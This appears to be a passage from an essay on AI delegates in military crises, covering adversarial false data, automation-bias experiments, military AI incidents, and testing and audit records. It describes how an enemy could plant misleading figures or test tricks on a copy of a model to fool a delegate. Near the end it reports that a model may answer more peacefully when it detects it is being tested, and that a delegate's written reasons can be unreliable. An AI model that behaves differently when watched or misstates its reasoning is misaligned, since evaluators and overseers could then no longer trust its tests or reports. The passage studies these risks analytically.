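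Rival governments are a harder case because they may want each other to lose, and they would not both trust any single agent to act for them. That lack of trust also rules out one remedy that worked in the budget setting, an extra agent with authority over the others. But in the clinic, instructing every agent to follow the same strict procedures raised Opus 5's success rate from 71% to 95%, above that of the single agent. Rivals can sometimes agree on procedures, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1972 for how their ships and aircraft should behave near each other at sea. A similar agreement could in principle cover AI delegates.

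### Feeding a delegate false data

An enemy can also cause errors on purpose. Armies have long tried to deceive each other, as the Allies did in 1944 when they used dummy tanks and false radio traffic to suggest a landing near Calais. Some tricks that would not fool a person can fool a machine. In 2018 Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign that a driver would still have recognized, and an image classifier mistook it for a speed limit sign in every laboratory test.

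Language models are prone to anchoring, so an enemy could also plant a misleading figure where a delegate was likely to read it. In the bargaining example, A ignores B's claims to be resolute, but it may not ignore satellite images or intercepted messages that B has faked for A's delegate to find. A third party might also fake an attack to start a war between the two sides.

False alarm rates measured in ordinary conditions are a poor guide to how often an AI system will err when an enemy designs data to fool it. A system that normally errs once in a thousand times might err nearly every time under such an attack. An enemy with a copy of the model could test thousands of tricks in private and use only the one that worked. If several agencies relied on the same model, that trick would probably fool all of them.

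### Trusting the machine too much or too little

Keeping a person in charge helps only if that person can tell when the machine is wrong. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how readily people accept a machine's advice. They gave 9,000 adults in nine countries seven or ten seconds to identify each aircraft as friendly or hostile. An AI system or a human analyst then usually offered an opinion, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer.

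People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the estimated rate was 20% among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% at its peak among those with a moderate amount, and 16% among those with the most. This suggests that a little familiarity may be riskier than none, though the differences are small. Changing an answer was not always a mistake, because the advice was often correct.

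In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) ran the same experiment on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the original sample of similar age and education. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. Those rates include trials in which the advice was correct; when the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8% and 18%. Cadets also paid more attention to whether the adviser had been extensively tested.

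Kahn and colleagues think military training may explain the difference, but they did not test this, and the cadets were also better at identifying aircraft in the practice rounds. The researchers also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, but that figure may be much too high. The number of trials roughly matches the total number of easy rounds with AI advice, including rounds in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer. If those rounds were counted, people who kept a correct answer would count as having rejected good advice.

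Accidents have involved both kinds of error. In 2003, two accidents involving Patriot missile batteries killed three people, partly because crews normally relied on automated settings that misidentified aircraft. In 1988, the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. A machine immune to stress that acted on its own identifications would have avoided the Vincennes disaster but not the Patriot accidents.

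A president who reads that a rival is 80% likely to back down can't check that estimate the way a person can check a machine's identification of an aircraft by looking at the picture. Slovic and Lin (2026) add that even accurate output can mislead, in their Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*. In their example, an AI system correctly detects mobile missile launchers on the move, and a worried official takes this as possible preparation for an attack. They also point to the surveys on bombing Iran, in which explicit casualty figures did not prevent psychic numbing.

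### What armed forces have used so far

The best-documented military uses of AI are finding targets and sorting intelligence. Kahn and colleagues cite reports that US Central Command extensively used the Maven Smart System in the 2026 war against Iran. Maven combines data from many sources to identify targets. Information reached senior commanders in minutes rather than the hours or days it used to take. In earlier use, twenty people with Maven performed about as well as a targeting cell of more than 2,000 had during the invasion of Iraq.

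At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can check it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, illustrates the danger of acting on AI assessments without verifying the intelligence behind them with the 28 February strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, which killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. AI was used in the campaign, but that does not establish that it caused this strike, or that human analysts working from the same intelligence would have avoided it.

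The case closest to an international crisis came during the same war. In spring 2026 the US military planned to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East after an intelligence report circulated in its ranks that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The report was false, and someone had used AI to help produce it, according to Lillis and Cohen (2026) in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, a CNN story based on sources familiar with the episode. Mehta (2026) writes in *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error* that officials discovered the error shortly before the operation.

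An AI-assisted mistake therefore nearly sent American forces aboard a ship belonging to another nuclear power. But people made a very similar mistake without AI in 1993, when the United States accused a Chinese ship, the Yinhe, of carrying chemical weapons ingredients to Iran and an inspection found none. It is unclear whether AI makes such errors more common, because no government has published how many reports analysts produce with and without it, or how many of each are wrong. The AI tools in these cases were all advisers, so the cases are only indirect evidence about delegates that signal or bargain for a state.

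### Cross-checks, tests and records

AI could make false alarms rarer. Agahi describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024 to judge whether an object is a missile from its speed, shape and altitude. Other systems could compare a suspected launch with the heat signatures of known missiles, or detect a faulty sensor. If such tools cut the false alarm rate in the example from 0.1% to 0.01%, the chance that a single alert meant a real attack would rise from 9% to about 50%. A system that checked satellites, radar and its own sensors at once would do what Petrov and the NORAD officers did, but faster and for every alert.

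This only works if the readings are independent and people keep checking. Earlier research that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people accept more wrong advice from a system that is always highly accurate than from one whose accuracy varies. Operators of a very reliable warning system could therefore be badly prepared for its rare mistakes.

Developers can also test a delegate in far more crises than any leader will ever face, which gives them evidence about its reliability that no human leader could offer. Keay, writing for RUSI, ran hundreds of simulations and expects that AI analysts could examine millions. If a delegate made no disastrous choices in 3,000 independent test crises, developers could be 95% confident that its true rate of disastrous choices in crises of that kind was below about 1 in 1,000.

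Tests that resemble a real crisis are hard to design. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) identifies the difference between peacetime and crisis data as a key obstacle to making AI safe for nuclear decisions. There have been few real nuclear crises to learn from, and a rival would look for situations that the testers had missed. Chupilkin's results also suggest that a model may answer more peacefully when it detects that it is being tested.

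A delegate can keep a complete record of the data it received and the choices it made. Investigators could rerun a decision with one report removed to see whether it changed, whereas historians must rely on conflicting memories to decide what Arkhipov did aboard B-59. The delegate's written reasons would be less reliable, as Anthropic's experiments with the "desperate" pattern showed. During a crisis, a government could show its rival the records to prove that a move had been an accident, but that would also reveal what information its delegate had and how to fool it.
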